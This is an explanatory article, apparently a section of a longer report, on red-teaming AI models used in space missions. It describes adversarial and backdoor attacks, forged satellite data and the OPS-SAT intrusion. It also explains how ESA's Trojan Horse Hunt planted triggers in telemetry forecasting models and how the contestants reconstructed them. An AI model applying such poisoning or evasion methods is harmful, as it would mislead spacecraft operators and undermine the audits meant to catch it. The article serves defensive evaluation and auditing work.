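An attacker on the ground probably could not trigger these backdoors. One of the six bands detects thin, high cloud at a wavelength that moisture in the air almost completely blocks, so a white sheet in a field would not appear in it. The band's pixels are also 60 metres across, while the smallest trigger corresponds to a square 20 metres across, so no real image from this camera could contain such a sharp white square in that band. An attacker would have to edit the image file, and a simple check for impossible detail might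 catch the edit. Testing a trigger that a physical object can produce would have revealed more about the threat from outside attackers.

### Forged fire data

*Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) studies Earth observation satellites that don't properly secure the radio link to the ground. In the simulated attack, the attacker transmits false data over the satellite's real signal with radio equipment that anyone can buy, and the ground station receives the false data instead. The attack, which the researchers call overshadowing, doesn't depend on weaknesses in the model. Shigol and colleagues cite it as a way to create fake fire detections in data from MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites.

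An attacker can make a fire detection model report a false fire by supplying an image that looks like what the satellite would have sent during a real one. This takes no gradients, access to the model or subtle pattern. Even a perfect detector would report the fire, so making the model more robust to small changes wouldn't help, and a red team that tested only the model would never find the weakness. Operators could have the satellite sign its data cryptographically, or compare a suspicious fire with images from another satellite or ground station.

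Firefly is more realistic than the other attacks described here in that it needs less access. But it depends on an unsecured link, and the attacker's signal must be strong enough at the ground station's antenna to overpower the satellite's. In related work, Salkield, Birnbach and colleagues (2023) warn against generalising from satellite navigation signals, which cheap equipment can forge, to other systems such as links with high data rates, and write that nobody knew what forging those would require. Engineers can therefore determine whether a given mission is at risk by examining its radio link, without testing the model.

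### Making a spacecraft miss its target

The most serious failure that these experiments simulate is a spacecraft going off course as it approaches another. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images. The team, from City, University of London, and ESA, built the network with ESA funding, then trained and tested it on 32,500 computer-generated images of the satellite Jason-1. Its average errors on the test images were 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation.

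Those errors may be too low, because near-identical images may have ended up in both the training and test sets. Each simulated approach produced 2,500 images over about 50 metres, so neighbouring images were taken about 2 centimetres apart.

In the attack simulation, a camera started 60 metres from the satellite and was meant to stop 10 metres away, to within a metre. Wang and colleagues used FGSM to alter 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive images, beginning at one of six distances, and counted the attack as a success if the camera missed its stopping point. The table shows how many of the 24 combinations caused a miss, along with the accuracy of an attack detector on photographs taken in a laboratory.

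| ε | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Misses out of 24 | Detector accuracy in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 13 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 13 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 90.44% |

Late attacks did the most harm, presumably because the camera had less time to recover. Attacks of 15 or 20 images that began within 30 metres caused a miss in 19 of 30 cases.

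An ε of 0.05 caused five times as many misses as an ε of 0.1, even though the perturbation was smaller. FGSM takes a single step of fixed length, so a longer step can overshoot the most damaging change. The direction of the error may also matter, because an error that makes the camera stop early is easier to correct than one that carries it past the target. Wang and colleagues report only one outcome for each combination, so chance could also explain some of the difference. They didn't test whether random noise of equal size would cause similar errors.

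The simulated guidance is also much more fragile than a real spacecraft's would be. As printed, its rule places the camera one metre on from the network's estimated position, so any error in the estimate immediately puts the camera in the wrong place. A real spacecraft can't jump like this, and its software would normally combine many measurements over time. The Kalman filter that ECSS suggests for its safety cage would probably reject a sudden jump of several metres. It might still miss an error that grows slowly, which a red team should test next.

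The attacker in this experiment needs the network's weights, the target's true position and the ability to alter images between the camera and the computer while the spacecraft is moving. An attacker with that much access could probably do more harm by simpler means. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a way to carry out the attack physically.

### Detecting the attack

Wang and colleagues' detector doesn't examine the images themselves. For each image, it calculates approximate Shapley values for 1,000 numbers inside the position network, and a second network looks for patterns in them that suggest an attack. Wang and colleagues trained it on 15,000 ordinary images and 15,000 attacked ones. They report an average accuracy of 99.21% in simulation and 96.29% in the laboratory. (The individual figures in their tables actually average 99.5% and 97.8%.)

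For the laboratory test, the researchers built a one-ninth scale model of Jason-1 and used a robot arm to move a camera towards it. This added real sensor noise and lighting, but they replaced the background with black, so the detector was never tested with the Earth behind the target. The photographs correspond to distances between 51 and 17 metres, which leaves out the last few metres, where the simulated attacks were most dangerous.

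The detector was weakest against the smallest changes, which caused no misses in simulation. This is only partly reassuring because small changes affected position estimates more on the laboratory photographs than on the simulated images.

The accuracy figure also combines missed attacks with false alarms. In the laboratory, each clean image had a 20% chance of starting an attack that lasted ten images, so roughly 70% of the images were under attack. A detector that always raised the alarm would have been about 70% accurate. On a real approach, nearly every image will be clean. If the camera takes one image per second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, an hour's approach will produce about 36 false alarms, and the crew or the software will soon disregard the detector.

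The bigger problem is that the detector was trained and tested only on FGSM. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for a change that fools both networks at once. Until someone tests such an attack, the results show only that FGSM leaves recognisable traces, which other attacks may not leave.

City St George's, University of London, says that the detector can be built into a spacecraft's guidance system. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the calculations could be fast enough and that correcting the position after an alarm is still an open problem. During a slow approach, the obvious response to an alarm is to stop or back away, provided the attacker can't exploit the alarm to keep the spacecraft from ever docking.

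### Damage without an attacker

The same design works as a *flaw search* if the experimenter replaces the worst possible change with one that will occur naturally or through aging. Woo and Lee did this almost by accident when they added artificial weather to images with no pattern in them. Their detector's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 34.2%, a relative loss of 39%.

The 39% loss of accuracy doesn't measure how a satellite model would perform in bad weather, because some of the simulated effects don't match what a satellite sees. For each image, the software picked one of seven effects, including no change. One darkened the image by a random amount, sometimes almost to black, and another drew streaks of rain 20 pixels long. Du and colleagues used the same kinds of effect, taken from a tool written for pictures of roads. Streaks of rain aren't visible from orbit because cloud hides them. A test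 for satellite models needs haze, thin cloud, cloud shadows and low sun instead.

Better test data exist for spacecraft navigation. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) describes SPEED+, a dataset from Stanford University and ESA that combines simulated images of a satellite called Tango with photographs of a physical model. One set of photographs imitates direct sunlight, and another imitates the softer light reflected by the Earth. A team can train a network on the simulated images and measure how much worse it does on each set of photographs. An international competition on this problem ran in 2021 and 2022, and researchers have made considerable progress since.

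New regions and seasons are harder to imitate, because recolouring the trees doesn't turn a July image into an October one. Testers need real images from the new conditions, and they need to check whether a model does worse in a new region because the region is unfamiliar or because it is harder to classify. Suppose a crop model trained in France gets 90% of fields right in France and 70% in Kenya. If a model trained in Kenya gets only 72% right there, unfamiliarity accounts for about 2 points of the loss, and the rest comes from Kenyan fields being harder to classify. If the Kenyan model gets 88%, retraining on Kenyan images would recover most of the loss.

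A tester simulating a lost band has to know what the broken detector would send. The output might be zeros, the last valid reading or noise, and a model could work with one and fail on another. Ground software may also fill the gap with an estimate from neighbouring bands, in which case the tester should use the same software.

*Calibration drift* is a gradual change in the relationship between the light reaching a detector and the number it records. A simple simulation multiplies each band by a factor and adds a constant. A 5% loss of brightness in every band doesn't affect models that use ratios between bands, but the same loss in only the near-infrared band makes every ratio involving it wrong by about 5%. Testers should therefore let the bands drift separately as well as together.

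Much of this evidence comes from old models. Woo and Lee were still attacking YOLOv3 in 2026, mainly because its objectness scores make the attack easy to measure. Du and colleagues report that patterns made for its predecessor, YOLOv2, work poorly on YOLOv3, so patterns made for YOLOv3 may not work on today's networks. Many teams now start from *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to a particular task. These models may handle haze or unfamiliar regions better because their training images are more varied, but the car experiments can't show whether they do.

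A robustness benchmark can compare old and new models if it applies the same degradations to both at several strengths. It should report accuracy on the degraded images as well as the loss in accuracy, because the loss alone can mislead. If one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 72% in haze and another's falls from 75% to 68%, the second has lost less, but an operator should still choose the first because it remains more accurate.

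### Bit flips in the model's memory

Charged particles in space can flip a bit in a satellite's memory, an error engineers call a *single-event upset*. Shigol and colleagues mention incidents on the communications satellite Galaxy 15 and the Hubble telescope, and note that radiation can alter a model's weights.

Engineers can study this on the ground with *fault injection*, another kind of flaw search:

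1. Run the intact model on a fixed set of images and save its answers.
2. Choose one bit of one weight at random and flip it.
3. Run the damaged model on the same images.
4. Record whether the answers stayed the same, changed harmlessly, changed enough to matter, or stopped making sense.
5. Restore the bit and repeat, usually thousands of times.

The error rate, the share of flips that led to a harmful change, depends heavily on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, one bit stores a number's sign, eight store its rough size (the exponent) and 23 store its digits. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 0.5.

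| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.0 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

A bit flip in a floating-point weight can be harmless, or it can make the weight so large that it will probably swamp everything else the network calculates. Engineers often shrink a model for a satellite by storing each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127. Flipping the top bit then turns 40 into −88, which is bad, but no flip can move a weight outside that range. The floating-point and integer versions therefore need separate tests.

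Testing every bit is rarely practical. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has 320 million bits. If 3,000 random flips all turn out harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of harmful bits, so as many as 320,000 could still be harmful. That may be acceptable for radiation, which strikes at random, but it is less acceptable if an opponent can choose the bits. Shigol and colleagues note that people can cause faults deliberately, with lasers or sudden changes in voltage.

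Fault injection measures only the chance that a flipped bit causes harm. To estimate how often harm will occur on a mission, engineers have to multiply this chance by the rate of upsets, which depends on the orbit, shielding and memory type. If one upset reaches the model's weights every ten days and 0.1% of those upsets are harmful, a harmful one will occur about once every 27 years.

But flips in stored weights accumulate, and each one affects every image until somebody repairs it, whereas a flip during a calculation spoils only one image. After a year at the same rate, the model would contain about 36 flipped bits, and the test of single flips would no longer describe it. Some memory corrects such errors automatically. A satellite without that memory can reload the model from a protected copy every day, so that a damaged weight spoils at most a day's images.

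## A competition to find planted backdoors in telemetry models

From May to August 2025, ESA ran a public competition called the Trojan Horse Hunt. The organisers hid backdoors in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry, and 217 teams tried to work out which patterns triggered them. In this *attack simulation*, the organisers played the attacker and the teams played the auditors who check a model before it goes into use. Because the organisers knew the triggers, they could measure how much each team missed. The best teams reconstructed most of the triggers closely, but they had a lot of help that a real auditor wouldn't get.

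### The auditor's problem

Engineers have to retrain telemetry forecasting models regularly because the space environment changes and the mission moves into new phases. Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who has to approve the updated model without seeing the new data. The auditor may lack permission to see it, or a subcontractor may have done the training.

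The organisers asked auditors for *trigger reconstruction*, which means recovering the pattern that the model reacts strongly to. A strong reaction alone doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because the model may have learned something legitimate, such as what a new sequence of commands does to the spacecraft. Spacecraft engineers could look at the recovered pattern and judge whether an attacker had put it there.

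### How the organisers planted the backdoors

The organisers started with 14 years of real telemetry from one ESA mission. They used three channels and averaged the readings over 10-minute intervals, which left 736,417 time steps. They then trained a clean N-HiTS model on these data. N-HiTS is a neural network that combines forecasts made at several time scales, and ESA's operations centre is considering it for operational use. The model reads 400 time steps, or nearly three days of data, and forecasts the next 400.

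Each trigger covers 75 time steps, or 12.5 hours, in three channels. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, explain how they planted one:

1. Take the last 10% of the archive and divide it into three equal parts.
2. Leave the first part clean, and add the trigger to the second and third parts at regular intervals.
3. Train a copy of the clean model further on the first two parts.
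4. Use the third part to check that the backdoor works.

They point out that this poisons only one-thirtieth of the archive. But it also poisons half the data in the update, which is a lot for an attacker to control.

The organisers made 45 altered models, 44 of which contained a backdoor, each with its own trigger. The other, model 37, was a decoy they had retrained only on clean data. They discarded some triggers because the model reacted too weakly or not at all. A real attacker would probably do the same, but this means the competition can't show how well anyone finds weak or unreliable backdoors.

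### Why accuracy checks miss the backdoor

Let X be the recent telemetry, T the trigger, f_c the clean model and f_p the poisoned one. Two conditions define the backdoor:

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X)

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

The first condition is that both models make nearly the same forecast from ordinary telemetry. The second is that the poisoned model adds a copy of the trigger to its forecast if the trigger is in the input. For example, if the trigger is a 12-hour dip in a voltage, the model forecasts another dip that won't happen.

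An attacker may not need to alter the live telemetry. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that someone who knows what a certain manoeuvre looks like in the telemetry could use that pattern as the trigger. Whenever the spacecraft performed the manoeuvre, the model would forecast it again. In the worst case, they write, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode, in which it shuts down everything but essential functions. That seems to require a system that acts on forecasts automatically. A milder result would be repeated false forecasts that confuse the controllers.

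Engineers who monitor accuracy compare forecasts with what happened next, Y, and average the error over N cases. On ordinary telemetry, the first condition makes the two models' averages almost equal:

(1/N) Σ |f_p(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ| ≈ (1/N) Σ |f_c(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ|

The second condition affects the average only if the trigger appears in the test data, and even then a few bad forecasts among thousands would hardly change it.

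### Scoring a reconstruction

The organisers compared each reconstruction with the true trigger at all 225 points (75 time steps in three channels). They divided the error at each point by the trigger's range, capped the result at 1 and took the average:

score = (1/225) Σ min(|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / range, 1)

y is the true trigger and ŷ is the reconstruction. A perfect answer scores 0. For example, suppose the trigger is (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and the reconstruction is (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The range is 0.2. Only the third value is wrong, by 0.1, which is half the range. The score is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.125.

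The organisers included zero when they calculated the range, because one trigger has the same value, −0.05, at every point. Otherwise its range would be zero, and calculating the score would require dividing by zero. With zero included, the range is 0.05.

A team's final score was its average over 30 of the 45 models. Scores on the other 15 determined the rankings on a public leaderboard, which teams could use to improve their methods during the competition.

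A team that submitted only zeros scored 0.173, which looks quite good on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. It scored this well because most triggers affect only one or two channels. Of the 90 channels in the 30 scored models, 45 had no trigger, so zeros were exactly right for half of them. On the other half, the average error was about 35% of the trigger's range.

The score also heavily penalises a reconstructed trigger that has the right shape but is slightly out of place. If the trigger is (0, 0.1, 0, 0) and a team answers (0, 0, 0.1, 0), two of the four values are wrong by the whole range, so the team scores 0.5. A blank answer would get a better score of 0.25. The organisers knew about this problem and tried to avoid triggers with a short peak.

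The organisers set the decoy's range to a billionth, so almost any nonzero value counted as completely wrong. A team that reported a false trigger in just one of the decoy's channels added about 0.011 to its final score, which is more than the difference between first and second place.

### The organisers' search

As a starting point for the teams, the organisers adapted Neural Cleanse, which Islam and colleagues had used on image models. Their version begins with a blank candidate trigger, δ, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the candidate to lower this loss:

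loss = −1.5 × (change in the forecast) + 2 × (difference between input and forecast) − 0.5 × (size of δ)

The first term favours candidates that change the forecast a lot. The second favours candidates that make the forecast resemble the input, since the backdoor copies its trigger. The third makes the search less likely to settle on a blank candidate.

The method first adds short spikes to each channel and keeps only the channels where the model reacts. It then searches those channels one at a time and smooths the result.

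This baseline scored 0.150, only slightly better than a blank answer. One reason may be that its second term compares the forecast with the whole input. Telemetry normally differs between the last three days and the next three, so the difference is large even with the true trigger. The winner avoided this by comparing the model's forecasts with and without the trigger.

### How the winner found the triggers

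Ambros Marzetta, who entered as AmbrosM, assumed that people had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple, conspicuous shapes. His method had five steps:

1. Try 35 starting shapes, such as waves, lines and steps, in different combinations of channels. Put each one at five positions in the input and keep the best.
2. Make small changes of 16 kinds, such as stretching, shifting and tilting the shape, and keep those that help.
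3. Refine the shape by gradient descent, which works out how to adjust every value at once to improve the result.
4. Replace the candidate with the model's response to it, and repeat.
5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

To choose between candidates in the first three steps, he looked for the highest value of this ratio:

‖f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X)‖ / (‖f_p(X + δ) − (f_p(X) + δ)‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

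The ratio's numerator measures how much the candidate changes the forecast, and its denominator measures how badly the model copies the candidate. If a candidate changes the forecast by 1 and the copying error is 0.5, the ratio is about 2.5. Reducing the copying error to 0.1 raises the ratio to about 20. A blank candidate has no copying error, but it doesn't change the forecast either, so its ratio is 0.

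The fourth step is called *fixed-point iteration*. Define the model's response to a candidate as

G(δ) = f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X)

The backdoor's two defining conditions imply that G(T) ≈ (f_c(X) + T) − f_c(X) = T. The true trigger is therefore a fixed point of G, meaning that the model's response to it is the trigger itself. If a candidate is already close to T, applying G repeatedly may bring it closer.

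Suppose the trigger's true value at one point is 0.10, the candidate's is 0.06, and the model halves the error each time. The candidate goes to 0.08, then 0.09, then 0.095. But if the model multiplies the error by 1.5 each time, the candidate moves away from the answer, to 0.04 and then 0.01. Zero is another fixed point, because adding nothing to the input changes nothing in the forecast, so a candidate that starts too weak may shrink to zero. The earlier steps therefore have to find a good starting shape. Marzetta reported that the iteration worked very well for some triggers, but that he still needed gradient descent to get closer to the best answer.

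The second-place team, ESA Sports, came from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna. It used an evolutionary search, which started with 100 candidates and combined and randomly altered the best of them over 50 generations. Its loss had 12 terms, but the team sought much the same thing as Marzetta, a strong response that closely copied the candidate. Both teams tested their candidates at several positions in the telemetry, which Kotowski and colleagues say made the results significantly more accurate.

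### Results

| Entry | Score | Computing time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | None |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Most popular shared notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Shotte (third place) | 0.057 | Not published |
| ESA Sports (second place) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (first place) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

If Marzetta got the channels without a trigger exactly right, his average error on the channels with one was about 9% of the trigger's range, compared with 35% for a blank answer.

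Most teams did far worse. Only half beat a blank answer, and 34% beat the organisers' baseline, which Kotowski and colleagues attribute largely to a code notebook that the contestant MichaelHiggins212 shared publicly. Teams in 15th to 30th place copied it, so their results are weak evidence of how many people could have found the triggers independently. Only 16% of the 1,396 people who signed up submitted anything, the lowest share among 25 comparable competitions on the same website that year.

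Kotowski and colleagues call the order of the top five "indisputable" because the differences were statistically significant. However, their test compared the teams at 6,750 points, which are far from independent, when it should have compared them on the 30 models. Marzetta may well have had the best method, but the evidence is weaker than the test suggests.

### The triggers that stayed hard

The hardest trigger was number 31, a large-amplitude square wave in two channels. The best score on it was 0.043. ESA Sports got the period right but smoothed the corners until the wave looked like a sine. Shotte reproduced the corners but got the amplitude badly wrong, perhaps because most of its reconstructions never went above 0.05.

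Number 19 was a random, rapid oscillation, which the organisers included to check whether the methods could find a pattern nobody would guess. Marzetta and Shotte both reconstructed it accurately, which is good evidence that Marzetta's method doesn't depend entirely on his list of simple shapes. ESA Sports did poorly, mainly because its smoothing filter removed the rapid changes.

Other triggers were hard to place in time. Number 20 was a wavelet, a short burst of waves that fades out at both ends. The top three teams all found its shape, but none centred it correctly. The poisoned model reacts in nearly the same way if the wavelet arrives slightly early or late, so the teams couldn't work out the exact position from its responses. The organisers had expected this problem with some triggers, including numbers 22 and 26, which were two of the four hardest scored triggers. A shift of a few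 time steps would hardly matter to an auditor, since an engineer could still recognise the pattern. The scores for these triggers therefore understate the teams' ability.

Different teams did best on different triggers. Taking the best submission for each of the 30 models would have given an average score of 0.016, about a third of Marzetta's. An auditor couldn't choose that way without knowing the answers, but could run several methods and look more closely wherever they disagree.

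### Using planted flaws to measure a red team

Because the backdoors were planted, we can estimate the power of a team's search, which is its chance of finding a flaw that is there. The competition scored how closely teams reconstructed each trigger, so to estimate power we have to decide what counts as finding one. The shared notebook missed four triggers completely and got the shapes of another eight badly wrong. It isn't clear whether Kotowski and colleagues counted these among all 44 backdoors or only the 29 that affected the final ranking. If reporting anything counts as finding a trigger, the notebook's power was between 86% and 91%. If the shape has to be roughly right, its power was between 59% and 73%.

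Marzetta's reconstructions were mostly close, with some errors at the edges and in a few shapes. Even if he found all 29, the sample is small enough that his method could still miss up to about 10% of such backdoors (the 95% upper bound by the rule of three).

That figure is for the best of 217 teams, and an operator who hires a single team has no guarantee of getting the best one. Half the teams would have done as well or better by submitting zeros. Professional auditors might do better, since many of the contestants were probably trying the problem for fun. But the result of a search still depends heavily on who does it, so an operator would be wise to test a red team on planted flaws before trusting it to clear a model.

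### How much easier this was than a real audit

A method that did well in the competition might do much worse in a real audit, because the organisers made the task easier in several ways.

The most important hint was that the backdoor copies its trigger into the forecast. Marzetta's ratio and his fixed-point iteration both depend on this. If an attacker instead trained the model to forecast a sudden drop in voltage whenever it saw a small ripple in temperature, the ripple would no longer be a fixed point, and the ratio would give no reason to prefer it over other patterns. An attacker who had read about the competition could easily choose a backdoor of this kind.

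The organisers also revealed the length of the triggers. Marzetta's method took about 17 minutes per model, which is short enough for any operator to run it on every update. Repeating the search for every length from 1 to 400 time steps would have taken nearly five days per model on the same hardware. More channels would make the search harder still, because the number of possible combinations rises from seven with three channels to over a million with 20, although testing each channel for a reaction first would rule out many of them. The organisers neither limited nor scored computing time, and they acknowledge that the top methods wouldn't scale well to unknown trigger lengths and more complicated responses.

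The shapes were mostly simple. The organisers had published a sine wave as an example, and Marzetta based the size of his starting shapes on it. Teams could also submit three times a day and use their scores on the public leaderboard to tell whether their guesses were improving, feedback that a real auditor never gets.

The organisers told the teams that every model contained a trigger, but one model was a decoy. An auditor's hardest decision is often whether there is anything to find. The decoy was meant to test this, and the organisers say it puzzled many teams. ESA Sports set its answer for the decoy to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle on a pattern. A total of 170 teams got a perfect score on the decoy, but so would a team that had given up and submitted zeros for every model. With only one decoy, nobody can estimate how often these methods raise a false alarm.

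### TrojAI

TrojAI, a much larger programme, used many clean models as decoys. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began the programme in 2020, and NIST ran most of the testing. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

| | Trojan Horse Hunt | TrojAI |
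|---|---|---|
| Models | 45 telemetry forecasting models | 19,264 models, including image classifiers and malware detectors |
| Models without a backdoor | 1 | About half |
| Main question | What is the trigger? | Is there a backdoor? |
| Who ran the search | The teams | NIST, on isolated computers |
| Main score | Distance from the true trigger | ROC-AUC |
| Most teams in one contest | 217 | 31 |

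TrojAI teams submitted software, and NIST ran it offline on hidden models. This tested whether the software could work without a person stepping in the way ESA Sports did with the decoy.

The *ROC-AUC* is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Suppose two poisoned models get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones get 0.5 and 0.1. The poisoned model has the higher score in three of the four pairs of a poisoned and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

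Software that reconstructs triggers did well in more than half of the TrojAI rounds. The best of these detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in the rounds on image classifiers, but the one listed for a round on network traffic scored 0.71. Scores also varied between teams. In one image round in February 2021, three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.90 can still miss many poisoned models and raise mostly false alarms. If the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will catch only about 57% of poisoned ones. If an operator checks 1,000 model updates, of which 10 are poisoned, the detector will catch about six of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so only around one alarm in ten will be real.

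Reese and colleagues say that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some detectors reacted to models that were simply inaccurate. Others found patterns that nobody had planted but that still fooled a model, because it had learned a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. A telemetry model could also have such weaknesses, and the search methods from the Trojan Horse Hunt might report them as backdoors.

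TrojAI also tested how well detectors worked on unfamiliar backdoors. NIST ran software from three of the image rounds on the models from the other two. Several detectors that had done well in their own round did poorly on models from other rounds, although one group's later submissions worked more broadly. Some TrojAI triggers changed the colour of the whole image, which defeats methods that look for a small patch. Marzetta's reliance on copying could be a similar weakness.

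The teams in the Trojan Horse Hunt had the clean model from which all 45 models were retrained. Reese and colleagues found that having the clean model makes detection much easier, because an analyst can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and look for anything strange in the difference. Kotowski and colleagues had expected some of the top teams to try this, but every method they could document relied on searching for patterns that changed the forecast. It isn't known whether the other teams ignored the weights or compared them without success. An auditor should try the comparison, since operators will normally have the previous version of a model.

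Having the previous version also helps after an alarm. TrojAI found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Spacecraft operators can often avoid this problem by rejecting the update and using the old model until it becomes too inaccurate.

### What a harder test would add

For future competitions, Kotowski and colleagues suggest more sophisticated backdoors, several triggers in one model, varying delays before the response, and either many more poisoned models or a strict limit on computing time. With these changes, a competition would test how well search methods work against attackers who don't follow the organisers' rules. Hiding the trigger's length and the form of the response would probably make the biggest difference.

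More clean models would be just as useful, though their list doesn't include them. If a method raised no alarms on 300 independent clean updates, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its false alarm rate at about 1%. For each model, teams would have to give the probability that it contains a backdoor and reconstruct the trigger if there is one, so that organisers could score detection and reconstruction separately. The organisers could also slide each reconstruction a few steps in either direction and use the best match, so that nobody lost points for a harmless shift.

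Some of the clean models should have learned a new telemetry pattern, such as that of a manoeuvre the spacecraft had never performed. A search might well report that pattern as a trigger. The original reason for reconstructing triggers was to let engineers look at them and recognise the innocent ones, but the competition didn't test whether engineers can do this. Organisers could show spacecraft engineers an unlabelled mixture of planted triggers and new manoeuvres and count how many they identify correctly.

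## Who does the red teaming and with what access

The Trojan Horse Hunt was open to anyone, but most red teams are smaller and know more about the system they test. A developer's own engineers usually know the mission best and have full access to the system, but also have the most reason to want the model to pass. Outsiders have less to lose if they find a flaw, but may not have time to understand the system. The table compares five documented cases, and its ratings for independence and knowledge are judgements.

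| Testers | Independence | Knowledge of the mission | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and academic partners (PINEBERRY, the soil audit) | Low to moderate | High | Models, data and the mission's engineers |
| Outside security specialists (OPS-SAT, an ESA test satellite) | Moderate | Moderate | Permission to upload software, and a copy of the satellite on the ground |
| Military test team (SABER, a US programme) | Fairly high | Moderate | Varied on purpose |
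| Open crowd (Trojan Horse Hunt) | High | Low | Models and clean data |
| Independent reviewers (Genesis, a NASA probe) | Moderate | Low at first | Documents and meetings |

### The developer and its academic partners

ESA, which wants to use more AI in its operations, funds and oversees PINEBERRY, the project behind the catalogue of security risks and the Trojan Horse Hunt. The company KP Labs leads the technical work and develops the models, while a group at Warsaw University of Technology contributes research on security and explanation methods. ESA's operations centre checks the results against mission scenarios. According to *MI²Space*, the university's space team develops ways to validate, debug and audit AI for space missions in its research for ESA.

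The main advantage of this arrangement is contact with people who fly spacecraft. Kotowski and colleagues worked with ESA's operations engineers to identify poisoning of retrained telemetry models as a threat. An outside security firm might not have known how regularly operators need to retrain these models.

But the mission scenarios, Helios-9 and Odyssey, are hypothetical, and the project's five applications are proofs of concept. PINEBERRY could therefore find weaknesses typical of a kind of model, but not a mislabelled archive or a wrong setting in a particular model about to fly.

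The soil audit did examine a particular model, built by the EAGLEEYES team. None of the audit's seven authors had been on that team, but they were not independent of the organisations that had run the competition and planned to fly the winner. Three worked at both KP Labs, which built the satellite, and the Silesian University of Technology. One worked at ESA, which funded the audit, and the other three were at universities in Warsaw.

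Zaigrajew and colleagues used public code and the competition's data, so outsiders could have done much of the same work. The competition organisers on the team knew which farmer owned each field, so they could have gone further and checked whether the model was recognising farms, but the audit doesn't report any such check.

Jakub Nalepa of KP Labs and Przemysław Biecek of Warsaw University of Technology worked on both the soil audit and the Trojan Horse Hunt, so they could easily overlook the same problems in both.

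### The attack on OPS-SAT

OPS-SAT was a small satellite on which ESA let outside teams try software too risky for ordinary missions. In 2023 a team from the French company Thales took control of parts of it in an attack simulation for the space security conference CYSAT. ESA (2023) attributes the attack to Thales Alenia Space, a satellite builder that Thales owns jointly with the Italian company Leonardo. Thales says four researchers from its own offensive cybersecurity team carried it out, working with its accredited testing facility.

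ESA describes the attack roughly as follows:

1. The team uploaded software that looked harmless but introduced a vulnerability.
2. It later used the vulnerability to reach the satellite's control layer, which is normally off limits to experimenters.
3. It replaced an image from the camera and turned the satellite away from the direction in which it should have been pointing.

Thales also says its team could mask chosen places in the images. ESA later wiped the memory where the experiment had run and closed the route the team had used.

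The team attacked the satellite's software, not a machine learning model, so the exercise couldn't reveal a flaw in a model. But like Firefly, it did show that an attacker could get around a model, for instance by masking a burning forest before the image reaches the fire detector.

The exercise provides little evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to break in, because ESA had given the team information about the satellite's inner workings and permission to upload software. ESA says that none of its other satellites run software from outside teams. Thales says that its researchers concealed their activities to avoid detection by ESA, but this is weak evidence that operators would miss a real attack, because ESA knew about the tests in advance and supervised them. In a better test of detection, only a few managers would know about the attack beforehand, and the operators would have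 to notice it themselves.

### A military red team

SABER, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA, will red team autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft rather than satellites. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so the results may not show how well the attacks would work in the field. Most experiments on satellite images have the same limitation.

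DARPA plans to compare white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box access, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Hidden-box probably means that the testers can't even query the system. An attack that works at all four levels is a much more serious threat than one that needs the model's weights.

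DARPA is assembling the red team from several contractors and a government group. Some contractors develop attacks, one combines them into a toolkit, and the government group carries them out. A company can apply with a single skill, such as hacking, because DARPA will combine it with others. Each exercise lasts at least seven days.

The red team in DARPA's SABER program could find attacks that a model's developers would probably miss, such as a break-in that alters a camera's images before the model receives them. It also has to consider vehicles with several sensors, where fooling one camera may achieve nothing. But the program looks only for deliberate attacks, so a vehicle could do well in its exercises and still fail in fog. DARPA's *SABER* notes that a lot of earlier work covers natural changes in a model's inputs.

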